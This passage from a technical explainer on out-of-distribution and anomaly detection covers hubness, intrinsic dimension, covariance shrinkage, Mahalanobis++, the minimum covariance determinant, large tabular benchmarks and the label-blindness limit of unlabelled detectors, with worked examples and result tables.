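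An audit by kNN distance can therefore flag antihubs, which may be far from most other points without being unusual, as Zimek and colleagues point out. In screening, a new input near the middle of the data is scored as more normal than it should be. An input exactly at the mean of the 1,000-feature Gaussian would be about 31.6 from a typical training input, while an ordinary new input is about 44.7 from one. A kNN detector would score the input at the mean as exceptionally normal, although no draw ever lands there. Typicality scores are meant to avoid this mistake.

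Hubs also appeared in real data. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 datasets of measurements, gene activity and text, and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of features and the skewness. The effect was weaker than in the simulations, probably because real features are far from independent.

### Data with fewer dimensions than features

Photographs of one road sign, taken from different distances and angles, may each have thousands of pixel values, but they differ only in the position of the camera, the lighting and perhaps the dirt on the sign. They therefore lie near a surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of pixel values. The number of dimensions of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

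Von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, argue that concentration depends on this number and not directly on the number of features. They define it by how fast the data fill up a growing ball. Let F(r) be the probability that a random input lies within distance r of x, and let f(r) be its rate of increase. The intrinsic dimension at that distance is

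ID(r) = r·f(r) / F(r)

If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this equals m. For example, if doubling the radius takes the number of neighbours from 10 to 40, the data look two-dimensional there, since 40/10 = 2², and if it takes the number to 80, they look three-dimensional. To estimate ID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, they use

−1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) )

which usually needs about 100 neighbours to be stable.

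Radovanović and colleagues used datasets that include six descriptions of the same 2,000 handwritten digits, so the two numbers can be compared without changing the digits.

| Description of the digits | Features | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Skewness of neighbour counts, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape measurements | 6 | 3.2 | −0.15 |
| Zernike moments | 47 | 7.7 | 0.93 |
| Karhunen–Loève coefficients | 64 | 11.8 | 1.25 |
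| Fourier coefficients | 76 | 11.5 | 1.28 |
| Profile correlations | 216 | 8.5 | 0.83 |
| Pixel averages | 240 | 11.8 | 1.04 |

The description with 216 features produces weaker hubs than the one with 64, and it also has a lower intrinsic dimension. Six descriptions of one dataset are too few to be conclusive, but across them skewness follows intrinsic dimension more closely than it follows the number of features.

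Beyer and colleagues had already found the same for concentration. When they generated points on a flat plane and described each one by 100 numbers, the contrast between near and far stayed about the same as for two features. They also say that distances remain meaningful in tightly clustered data if the new input falls inside a cluster. That condition may fail in OOD detection, because a foreign input may fall outside every cluster. Its nearest cluster can then be almost arbitrary, although the distance to that cluster may still be large enough to flag the input.

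Low intrinsic dimension helps some distance measures more than others. Suppose data on a plane have 998 surplus features that contain only faint noise. These features add almost nothing to a Euclidean distance. But if the engineer rescales every feature to variance 1, or uses the Mahalanobis distance, the noise in each surplus feature counts as much as the variation in the plane, and the noise again masks remoteness. So rescaling, which stopped network features with large values from dominating k-means, can make a distance a worse measure of remoteness.

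Von Brünken and colleagues also turn intrinsic dimension into an outlier score. Many of a cluster's members are at nearly the same distance from an input far outside it, so the count of neighbours rises from none to very many within a small range of distances, which makes the estimated dimension high. If the neighbours are evenly spread between distances of 10 and 11, the estimate is about 21, even if the data have only three features. Their score, IDOS, works like LOF but compares an input's estimated dimension, instead of its density, with those of nearby inputs. They report that IDOS is considerably more precise than standard methods, especially on large datasets with many features. It needs about 100 neighbours, so it works poorly for small groups, though averaging over smaller neighbourhoods helps somewhat.

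### Which directions to keep

If only some directions separate ID from OOD inputs, a detector should ignore the rest. Li and colleagues measured how much that would help. They took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, and used three OOD collections: photographs of classes outside ImageNet, textures, and plants and animals. For each pair of network and collection, they ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the ID and OOD features together. PCA finds perpendicular directions, called components, and orders them by how much the data vary along them, from most to least. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC.

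The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any score on these features could do by training a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features. For the vision transformers, choosing the right components closed nearly the whole gap to that classifier. The remaining gap came from OOD images whose features were indistinguishable from ID ones. Choosing the best of four settings by its test result inflates the AUROC gain a little, but probably not by ten points.

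No deployed detector could use this procedure, because it needs the foreign inputs both to compute the components and to decide how many to keep. The choice also doesn't carry over from one kind of foreign input to another. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most in detecting new classes of object made the detector clearly worse at detecting textures and plants and animals. Even with a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, a large gap remained between the best ordinary score and the linear classifier, and choosing the components with foreign inputs closed much of that gap.

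**Principal components.** An engineer without OOD data can run PCA on the ID features and keep the components with the most variance. This reduces noise and the amount of data needed, and it helped Just and Ghosal's models distinguish clothes from digits. But the directions in which ID inputs vary most may not be the ones in which OOD inputs differ from them. In the example of road signs described by height and width, with a correlation of 0.9, the diagonal along which height and width agree has 95% of the total variance. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance therefore keeps only that diagonal. The tall, narrow sign at (2, −2), which was almost nine standard deviations from the mean, then falls exactly on the mean and is scored as the most normal input possible.

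Scoring an input by its distance from the retained components would detect that sign, but would miss inputs that are extreme along the diagonal. Using both scores restores the information that PCA discarded, along with some of the noise. Random projections, which replace the features with a smaller number of random mixtures, approximately preserve all the distances between inputs, so they speed up the search but leave distances as uninformative as before.

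Subspace methods look for outliers in small sets of features, which can differ for each input. In *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues use each object's neighbours to choose the features, then measure how far the object deviates from those neighbours in the chosen features. They report better results than methods that use all the features. However, if the method uses all the features to find the neighbours, the irrelevant ones influence which neighbours it finds. Zimek and colleagues call this a vicious circle, because choosing the right features requires the right neighbours, and finding those neighbours requires the right features.

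Searching many subspaces also produces false alarms. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features, 93.3% of ordinary inputs are more than three standard deviations from the mean on at least one feature, so a search for one strange feature will succeed for almost any input. A stricter limit fixes this for single features. If the detector flags an input only when some feature is more than 4.05 standard deviations from the mean, the false-alarm rate is 5%. This rule compares with the Mahalanobis distance as follows.

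| Foreign inputs, 1,000 features | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by largest single feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifted by 5 | 14% | 84% |
| Every feature shifted by 0.5 | over 99.9% | 18% |

The ID data are the same in both rows, but each detector does well on the change that the other mostly misses. Larger subspaces are harder to search because there are so many of them. Among 1,000 features there are about 500,000 pairs and more than 10²³ sets of ten, so a detector can examine only some of them. Zimek and colleagues advise choosing which ones before looking at the input being tested. Subspaces made of individual features suit sensor readings or account records better than neural-network features, where a meaningful difference may be spread over many features.

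**Cosine distance.** Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance as prone to the curse of dimensionality and note that researchers often consider cosine similarity better suited to long vectors. Cosine similarity doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, which helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't prevent concentration. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures rank neighbours identically. In the Gaussian with 1,000 features, the angle between two random inputs is 90°, give or take about 2°.

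The evidence on cosine distance and hubs is mixed. Radovanović and colleagues found that cosine distance also produced hubs on evenly spread data, with Gaussian data the one clear exception. Hubs arise in Gaussian data because some inputs have shorter vectors than others. Cosine distance ignores length, which probably explains the exception. Irrelevant features affect cosine distance as much as any other distance that weights all features equally. Its mixed record in the experiments of Sinhamahapatra and colleagues is therefore unsurprising.

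**Shrinking the covariance.** Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance matrix Σ with

(1 − λ)·Σ + λ·v·I

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. It pulls the estimated variances towards their average. In the example with 768 features and 1,000 inputs, λ = 0.5 narrows their range from between 0.015 and 3.5 to between 0.51 and 2.3, much closer to the true value of 1.

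However, shrinkage also weakens real correlations. For the road signs, λ = 0.5 halves the correlation to 0.45. The Mahalanobis distance of the tall, narrow sign then falls from 8.9 to 3.8, while that of the tall, wide sign rises from 2.05 to 2.35, so the narrow sign is still more unusual, but by much less.

An engineer can choose λ without OOD data by checking how well the resulting Gaussian fits held-out ID inputs. This is a sound way to reduce estimation error, but it may not give the best detector. On the ImageNet features where Li and colleagues found that a worse fit gave better detection, choosing λ by fit would have led to no shrinkage and the worst AUROC of the series.

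## What the methods assume about the data, and what happens when it is false

A detector can fail even with few features and plenty of training data if the data lack the structure its formula assumes. The methods assume different kinds of structure, and each assumption has a simple counterexample.

| Method | Structure it relies on | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian, Mahalanobis distance | One cloud, densest at its mean | Data on a ring |
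| Several Gaussians with a shared covariance | Groups with the same spread and shape | A tight group beside a loose one |
| kNN distance | Similar spacing everywhere | A tight group beside a loose one |
| LOF | Neighbours from the input's own group | A loose group that runs up to a tight one |
| Small-cluster rules | Few foreign inputs, no small legitimate groups | A network flood, or a rare domestic sign |
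| All of them, to differing degrees | Training data almost free of anomalies | A fault that repeats |

### One cloud, densest in the middle

Suppose a detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to check a ship's compass. It stores each heading θ as (cos θ, sin θ), so that 359° and 1° lie close together and every genuine reading falls on a circle of radius 1. If all headings are equally common, the mean is (0, 0) and the coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1/2. Every genuine reading then has a Mahalanobis distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. A failed compass that sends (0, 0) gets a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every genuine reading.

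Methods that use individual training readings can detect the dead compass. With one training reading per degree, a genuine heading is less than 0.01 from its nearest neighbour, while the dead compass's reading is 1 away from all of them. A mixture of about eight Gaussians spaced around the circle would also flag it. A typicality test would flag it too, because its distance of 0 is far below the normal 1.41.

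Assuming the wrong shape can also cause false alarms if the engineer takes the threshold from Gaussian theory. A Gaussian has 0.27% of its values more than three standard deviations from the mean. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has 1.4%, about five times as many. Setting the threshold from held-out scores corrects the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't help detect the dead compass.

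### Groups with the same spread

Data that fall into several groups need several Gaussians. A group may have too few inputs to estimate its own covariance matrix, so engineers often use one matrix for all the groups, computed from each input's deviation from its own group's mean. In the twelve-point example, the three groups' shared standard deviation is 0.92, almost entirely because of the loose group. The input 11.0 is then only 0.87 standard deviations from the tight group's mean, so the detector ranks it as more normal than 0, 1, 3 and 4, which are all training values. It would be 5.7 standard deviations from that mean if the detector used the tight group's own standard deviation of 0.14.

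In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested how well the features of real networks fit this model, to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. A Swin transformer classified 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and a vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg classified 84.5%. But on photographs of unfamiliar classes, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with the Swin network and 31.3% with the augreg one.

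If each class were Gaussian, nearly all its feature vectors would have about the same length, √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where μ is the class mean and tr Σ is the sum of the features' variances. In the Swin network, the lengths varied much more than that, both within classes and between them. In the augreg network, they roughly matched the Gaussian prediction.

Müller and Hein also measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as a proportion. The mean squared departure, averaged over all directions, was 0.26 for the Swin network and 0.05 for the augreg one. The square roots of these figures show that a class's variance was typically off by about 50% for Swin and 22% for augreg.

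The varying lengths of the feature vectors distort the score. In the Swin network, short vectors got low OOD scores and long ones got high scores, whether or not the photograph was out-of-distribution. Many out-of-distribution photographs had short vectors, so the detector missed them. Detection improved when the researchers lengthened the vectors of out-of-distribution photographs and got worse when they shortened them.

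A short feature vector can look normal to a method that scores inputs by their distance from the class mean. Suppose there are 1,000 features, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 within a class. An ordinary input's squared distance from its class mean is then about 1,000. A vector of zeros has a squared distance equal to the squared length of the class mean, which is only 400 if the mean has length 20. The method therefore scores the vector of zeros as more normal than an ordinary input. This can affect plain images, such as all-black ones, because they tend to produce small activations and therefore short vectors.

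Mahalanobis++ remedies this by dividing every feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. For the Swin network, this reduced the mean squared deviation from the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. Müller and Hein tested the method on 44 ImageNet networks and averaged FPR95 over five out-of-distribution datasets.

| Network | kNN distance | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
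|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| Vision transformer, augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were the ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers, whose vector lengths were already well behaved. The SupCon network contributed a noticeable part of the average gain, which would still be about 6.6 percentage points without it. Normalising also fixed failures on easy inputs. In tests on 17 kinds of synthetic noise and plain images, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 10% or more on ten kinds with a Swin network and on 14 with a CLIP network, while Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all 17 with both networks.

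It is less clear that the better Gaussian fit causes the improvement in detection, since Li and colleagues found mixtures that fit better but detected worse. The experiment with lengthened and shortened vectors suggests a more direct cause, that normalising stops length from outweighing everything else. Müller and Hein also report that the number of classes among wrongly rejected ID images rose from 634 to 728 out of 1,000, which they take as a sign that the shared covariance fits more classes. They treat all 1,000 as the ideal, but with 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% at random would affect only about 920 classes.

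All of these networks learned from class labels, and the score uses a mean for each labelled class. The results therefore don't show how much normalising would help a detector that uses a single overall mean.

### Tighter clusters

Loose, uneven classes can spoil the Gaussian model, but training the network to produce tighter ones made detection worse in one experiment. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty that grows with the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The penalty raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%, averaged over house numbers, a selection of CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

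The evidence for harm is weak. The comparison used one training run of each version. Over five runs with the penalty, the AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the difference of 1.17 points could be mostly chance. The final score also came from a small network trained on real house numbers and noise as examples of OOD inputs, so it is hard to tell what happened to the Mahalanobis distance itself.

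Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes for foreign inputs to stand out, and that they make the shared covariance matrix unstable. He didn't test either explanation separately. The ratio of distances between classes to distances within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, which is hard to reconcile with classes moving closer together unless all distances shrank. Still, his result agrees in direction with that of Peng and colleagues, whose method also pulls classes tightly around prototypes and did worst on the CIFAR-10 photographs that most resembled its training data.

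### Neighbours of the same kind

Plain kNN distance accepts 11.0 in the twelve-point example because it applies the loose group's spacing to the tight group. LOF corrects this by comparing an input with its neighbours, which works only if the neighbours belong to the same group as the input.

Suppose the loose group runs from 0 to 8 in steps of 1, and the tight group still runs from 10.0 to 10.4. A new input at 9 continues the loose group's even spacing. With k = 3, however, its nearest neighbours are 8, 10.0 and 10.1. Two of those are in the tight group, where the density is almost six times the density at 9. The LOF of 9 is therefore about 4.1, nearly as high as the 4.3 that 11.0 got in the original example with k = 2. Its kNN distance is only 1.1, which is ordinary for the loose group, so kNN distance, the simpler method, gives the better answer here.

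### Clean training data

Contamination affects every method, and in an audit the anomalies can even prevent their own detection. For example, a common rule flags any value more than three sample standard deviations from the mean, but it can never flag anything in a set of ten values.

To see why, suppose one of n values is a distance a from the mean. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(n − 1). The sample variance s² divides the total of all the squares by n − 1, so

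s² ≥ (a² + a²/(n − 1)) / (n − 1) = a²·n/(n − 1)²

and therefore

a/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

In a sample of ten readings, none can be more than 9/√10 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. If nine readings are 0 and the tenth is a million, the mean is 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 316,000, so the tenth reading is 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore needs at least eleven values before it can flag one.

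More data doesn't help if the same fault keeps recurring. If a share q of the readings are identical faults, none of them can be more than √((1 − q)/q) sample standard deviations from the mean. At q = 0.1 this limit is 3, so once a tenth of the readings carry the same fault, a rule that flags readings more than 3 standard deviations from the mean can't flag any of them. Statisticians call this masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when anomalies distort the mean and covariance so much that ordinary inputs appear far from the mean.

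In an audit, the same limit applies to the Mahalanobis distance with any number of features, so its square can't exceed (n − 1)²/n. With 110 inputs and 100 features, that limit is 108, but the usual 5% cutoff from the chi-square distribution is 124, so an engineer who used that cutoff would find no outliers.

In screening, the new input isn't part of the fit, so its distance has no upper limit. But anomalies in the training data can still distort the fit. Suppose 999 training readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one faulty reading is 1,000. The estimated standard deviation is then about 32, so a new input at 30 looks ordinary. A kNN detector would still find it far from its neighbours. The faulty reading could mislead a kNN detector only about inputs near 1,000, and only at k = 1, but it distorts the distances the Gaussian gives for all inputs.

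In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeated anomalies affect detection on real datasets. They split each dataset into training and test parts, then copied the anomalies in both parts up to six times. When the anomalies were copied six times, the median change in AUROC was −16.43% for unsupervised methods and close to zero for methods that learned from labelled anomalies. Nearly all of the unsupervised methods got worse, probably because they all rely in some way on anomalies being rare.

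### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), the robust estimator mentioned earlier, fits the mean and covariance to only h of the n inputs, roughly the h that fill the least volume. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm searches as follows:

1. Draw a small random subset, and compute its mean and covariance matrix.
2. Rank all n inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from that mean, and keep the h closest.
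3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h inputs, and go back to step 2 until the subset stops changing. Once the subset has h members, the determinant never rises from one round to the next.
4. Repeat from many random starts, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Finally, the algorithm enlarges the covariance by a constant factor, since the central inputs are less spread out than the data as a whole.

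If nine readings run from 9.6 to 10.4 in steps of 0.1 and a tenth is 50, the ordinary estimate puts 50 at 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. With h = 9, the MCD keeps nine readings and drops 50, because that shrinks the variance most. The remaining nine have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so 50 is about 146 standard deviations from the mean before the enlargement. If two of the ten readings were 50, any subset of nine would include at least one of them, so h would have to be 8 or less to exclude both.

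In general, the MCD withstands up to n − h arbitrary anomalies, because at least one subset of h inputs then contains none of them. However, h can't be too small, or the anomalies could fill a compact subset of their own. A subset that contains a very distant anomaly is certain to have a large determinant only if it also contains at least d + 1 good inputs, where d is the number of features. This requires h to be at least (n + d + 1)/2. With 1,000 inputs and 99 features, h must be at least 550, so the method withstands up to 450 anomalies, or 45%. With few features, the limit is just under half. Engineers who expect little contamination often set h to around 75% of the data, which gives a more precise estimate but withstands only 25% contamination.

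The MCD still assumes that the good data form one cloud. If 60% of a car's photographs show daylight and 40% show night, a subset with h = 55% can consist entirely of daylight photographs, and the detector may then flag every night photograph as an anomaly. The MCD can't distinguish a legitimate minority from contamination, for the same reason small-cluster rules can't.

### Whether kNN detection assumes nothing

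Sun and colleagues list freedom from distributional assumptions as the first advantage of kNN distance. To support this, they applied the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether data with several features are Gaussian, to their networks' features. Every class failed at the 5% level. With enough data, such tests reject even slight departures from a Gaussian, so the Gaussian model could still be useful even though it is wrong. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the Gaussian model with normalised features beat kNN distance by 14 percentage points on average. kNN distance had done better in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used different out-of-distribution images.

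kNN distance doesn't assume that the data has any particular shape, so it catches the dead compass. Its results still depend on three other choices or conditions.

A kNN detector treats inputs as similar if the chosen distance between them is small, so the choice of distance affects how well it works. On ImageNet, for example, its success depended on rescaling the feature vectors to length 1.

Sun and colleagues set the number of neighbours, k, to 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, choosing each value from ten candidates by validation. These values are about 1%, 40% and 100% of the number of training images in a class. No simple rule links them, so an engineer with a new dataset would have to find k again.

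**Adequate sampling.** A large distance is evidence that an input is foreign only if the training data cover every kind of legitimate input. Suppose one kind of sign makes up one in 10,000 of the signs a car encounters. A training set of 50,000 photographs will contain about five of them, so with k = 50, the k-th neighbour of such a sign will always be a different kind of sign. Hodge and colleagues place such signs inside the operational design domain, the range of conditions the engineers designed the system for, but outside what the model has learned. A large kNN distance can therefore mean either that the training data contain too few examples of a legitimate input or that the input is outside the domain.

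### Large comparisons on tabular data

If each method works only when its assumption holds, no method should perform best on every dataset, and the best one for a given dataset should depend on the kind of anomaly in it. Two large studies tested this on tabular data, such as medical measurements and sensor readings.

Han and colleagues compared 30 methods on 57 datasets, ten of which were images or texts already converted to feature vectors. Of the 14 unsupervised methods, none was significantly better than all the others. The researchers then replaced the real anomalies with four types of artificial ones.

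| Type of anomaly | How the researchers made it | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Same groups as the normal data, with the covariance multiplied by 5 | LOF |
| Global | Spread evenly over slightly more than the data's range | kNN distance |
| Dependency | Features made independent of each other | kNN distance |
| Clustered | Group means multiplied by 5 | One-class SVM, which fits a boundary around most of the data |

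LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, as we'd expect from the pair in the twelve-point example, where an anomaly's neighbours were other anomalies.

In these results, methods did best when their assumptions matched the type of anomaly, partly because the researchers generated the local anomalies to fit the definition behind LOF. More surprisingly, LOF beat every method that learned from labels on local anomalies when at most half of the anomalies were labelled. On the real datasets, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with only 1% of the anomalies labelled. Real datasets probably mix several types of anomaly, so no single assumption fits them as well.

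Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, kept the real anomalies and ran 33 unsupervised methods on 52 datasets. They averaged each method's AUROC over a range of sensible settings, because a user without labels can't pick the best one. The extended isolation forest performed best overall and was significantly better than 14 of the other methods. It cuts the data at random until each input is alone, and scores an input as anomalous if that takes few cuts.

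The researchers grouped the datasets by which methods did well on them. They called 17 "local" because methods like LOF did well there, and nearly all the rest "global".

| Method | Mean AUROC, all datasets | Mean AUROC, "local" datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 77.0% | 64.6% |
| MCD | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| Mean distance to k nearest neighbours | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| CBLOF without size weighting | 74.0% | 65.7% |
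| LOF | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| CBLOF with size weighting | 51.5% | 56.6% |

The extended isolation forest came first on the global datasets, with 84.9%. The MCD came second overall, which is impressive for a method that assumes the data form a single cloud. But the study didn't test the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so we can't tell how much the robust fit contributed. Weighted CBLOF performed close to chance, which confirms that multiplying by cluster size makes detection worse.

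The split between local and global datasets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted the datasets by the methods' results. That made it almost inevitable that LOF would do better on the "local" ones. As an independent check, two datasets that earlier researchers had built, one to be local and one to be global, fell into the expected groups. In a summary of the study, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes add that the split largely corresponds to whether the normal data form several clusters or one, and that only simulations could fully separate the two explanations.

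The ranking also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023), removed duplicate rows and used a somewhat different set of datasets. In that version, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour ranked first overall. Removing the duplicates may partly explain this, because a repeated anomaly has its own copies as nearest neighbours. In one dataset of donations, 583,905 of about 619,000 rows were duplicates.

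*A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviewed twelve popular methods and found that earlier comparisons differed in how they split the data, chose settings and even decided which class was the anomaly. Bouman and colleagues faced the last problem in their own comparison. On three of their datasets, some methods scored well below chance, and in two of the three the supposed anomalies were more like one another than the supposedly normal inputs were. The researchers swapped the labels and recalculated the results, which someone without labels could not have done.

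## What a detector without labels cannot see

A robust fit, a better distance or more data can fix many detection failures, but only if the numbers that describe an input reflect the difference that matters. If the twelve training values were the lengths of machine parts, no score computed from length could detect a part of the right length made from the wrong metal.

Learned features can have the same gap, and it is harder to notice there. Suppose a detector learns from unlabelled photographs of happy, sad and neutral faces, and has to flag an angry one. If its features encode the person's identity but not their expression, an angry photograph of someone gets the same feature vector as a happy one. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) trained a network on faces with SimCLR and mapped which parts of an image most affected its features. The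 eyebrows and mouth, which show the expression, had no strong effect.

### The label-blindness result

Yang, Yu and Desell call this problem label blindness and describe it with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) is the average number of bits needed to record a. The mutual information I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a|b) is the average number of those bits saved by knowing b, where H(a|b) is the entropy of a that remains once we know b.

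Suppose an image x consists of two independent parts, the person's identity x₁ and the expression x₂. Without labels, the network learns a substitute task y₁, such as matching altered copies of a photograph. Assume that x₁ alone determines the answer to this task. The features z are sufficient if they keep everything that x contains about y₁, which means that I(x; y₁ | z) = 0. Assume also that, among all sufficient features, training finds the ones that minimise

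L = I(x; z) − β·I(z; y₁)

The first term penalises stored information, and the second, weighted by β, rewards information that helps with the task. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that I(x₂; z) = 0 under these assumptions, so the features contain no information about the expression.

For example, suppose four equally common people each have two equally common expressions, and the task is to name the person. Storing the person takes 2 bits, and storing both the person and the expression takes 3. Both sets of features solve the task perfectly, so L is 2 − 2β without the expression and 3 − 2β with it, and minimizing L leaves the expression out.

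The general argument is similar. If the features z are a fixed function of x and are sufficient, they determine y₁, so H(z) = H(y₁) + H(z | y₁). The reward term is the same for all sufficient features, so among them L is lowest when H(z | y₁) = 0. The features then contain no information beyond y₁, which depends only on identity.

Choosing the training images by expression doesn't help. Identity and expression are independent, so a training set of only happy, sad and neutral faces has the same mix of people as one with every expression. The network's task is therefore the same, and storing the expression still doesn't improve its performance.

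If I(x₂; z) = 0, the features have the same distribution for every expression, and so does any score computed from them, such as a density, a distance or a cluster size. The AUROC for angry faces is then exactly 50%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID faces also accepts 95% of angry ones. More training data would only make the estimate of this shared distribution more precise.

In practice, features may contain a little information about the expression, which Yang, Yu and Desell call approximate label blindness. They use Fano's inequality to show that errors must still be common. If ID and OOD inputs are equally frequent and the features supply I bits about which is which, the error rate e satisfies

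−e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

This requires an error rate of 50% when I = 0, at least 44% when I = 0.01 bits, and at least 32% when I = 0.1 bits.

### How far real networks satisfy the premises

The proof needs three conditions that may not hold in practice:

- The substitute task depends only on parts of the input that are independent of the labels.
- The network discards everything the task doesn't need.
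- The OOD inputs differ from the ID ones only in the parts that the network discards. If all the angry photographs came from a different camera, the detector might flag them because of the camera.

Independence is doubtful even for faces. Contrastive learning trains a model to tell each photograph apart from all the others. Identity is enough for this if every person appears only once, but if the same person appears with several expressions, encoding the expression helps too. Yang, Yu and Desell mention that their dataset may contain the same face with different expressions.

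Minimal compression is the most questionable premise. Yang, Yu and Desell think it generally applies to deep networks, but the contrastive loss has no explicit term that penalises stored information. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up, *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), that full compression may not occur in practice, for example because a network has more parameters than it needs.

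An earlier experiment suggests that a network can keep a lot of information that is unnecessary for its task. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) examined a network trained only to recognise people. A simple classifier trained on the network's features with hundreds of examples identified the emotion correctly in more than 90% of face images.

However, that classifier learned from emotion labels which differences in the features relate to expression. A distance fitted to unlabelled photographs lacks that information, so differences between people can hide differences in expression, just as irrelevant features hid a shift in one feature out of 1,000. A detector can therefore perform at chance even when its features contain information about expression. A few labels could help in that case, but they can't recover information that the features have lost.

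### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Yang, Yu and Desell took the ID and OOD images from the same dataset to test detectors on inputs that overlap the training data as much as possible. They chose 25% of the classes at random as OOD, trained on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. They call the task adjacent OOD detection.

They used three datasets: photographs of faces with seven expressions, cars of 196 types distinguished by make, model and year, and 101 kinds of food. The labelled baseline was an ordinary classifier that flags an image when its highest class probability is low. They compared this with contrastive features, scored by kNN distance and by SSD, here the Mahalanobis distance from a single centre. They also tested features from a network trained to recognise rotations, and a diffusion model that fills in hidden parts of an image and gives a high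 OOD score if the result differs from the original.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled classifier, highest class probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Contrastive features, kNN distance | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Contrastive features, SSD | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation features, kNN distance | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model, perceptual difference | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |

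On faces and cars, every unlabelled method had an AUROC within about five points of chance. The contrastive results for faces varied by more than four points between splits, so they give little evidence that the method can detect new expressions. On food, contrastive features did better than chance but much worse than the labelled classifier.

The same kind of detector worked very well on images from a different source. With contrastive features and kNN distance, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 photographs was 99.7% for a detector trained on faces, 98.1% for cars and 99.8% for food. The features learned from faces were therefore good enough to detect photographs without a face, though almost useless for recognising a new expression.

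These results match the theory but don't prove that the features had lost the label information. The researchers didn't report training a classifier on the contrastive features to see whether it could recognise the held-out classes. Limited data may also have contributed to the results, since the car dataset has only 8,144 training images before any classes are held out.

Unlabelled detectors did much better on classes that look very different, such as airplanes and dogs, than on facial expressions. With classes held out from CIFAR-10, kNN distance on contrastive features had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the labelled classifier. SSD matched kNN distance on AUROC, and its FPR95 of 69.1% was slightly better than the classifier's 73.0%, although results varied a lot between splits. On CIFAR-100, kNN distance scored 68.8%, SSD 70.2% and the labelled classifier 78.3%. Yang, Yu and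 Desell suggest that contrastive learning captures the relevant features better on these datasets, whose classes also overlap less.

They also tested CLIPN, a version of CLIP trained to reject images that don't match a description. It needs the names of the ID classes, but no labelled training images. Its best variant scored 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, better than the labelled classifier, but no variant scored above 58.7% on faces. Broad pretraining helped when it had already taught the model the distinction the detector needed. CLIPN's pretraining data included many photographs of cars captioned with make and model, but images captioned "angry" often showed no human face.

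### Why labels are not a complete cure

Labels improved the results, but the classifier trained with them was still unreliable. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar expressions, it also accepted 88% of unfamiliar ones. Class labels teach a network to tell the labelled classes apart, but may not teach it to tell them from a new class.

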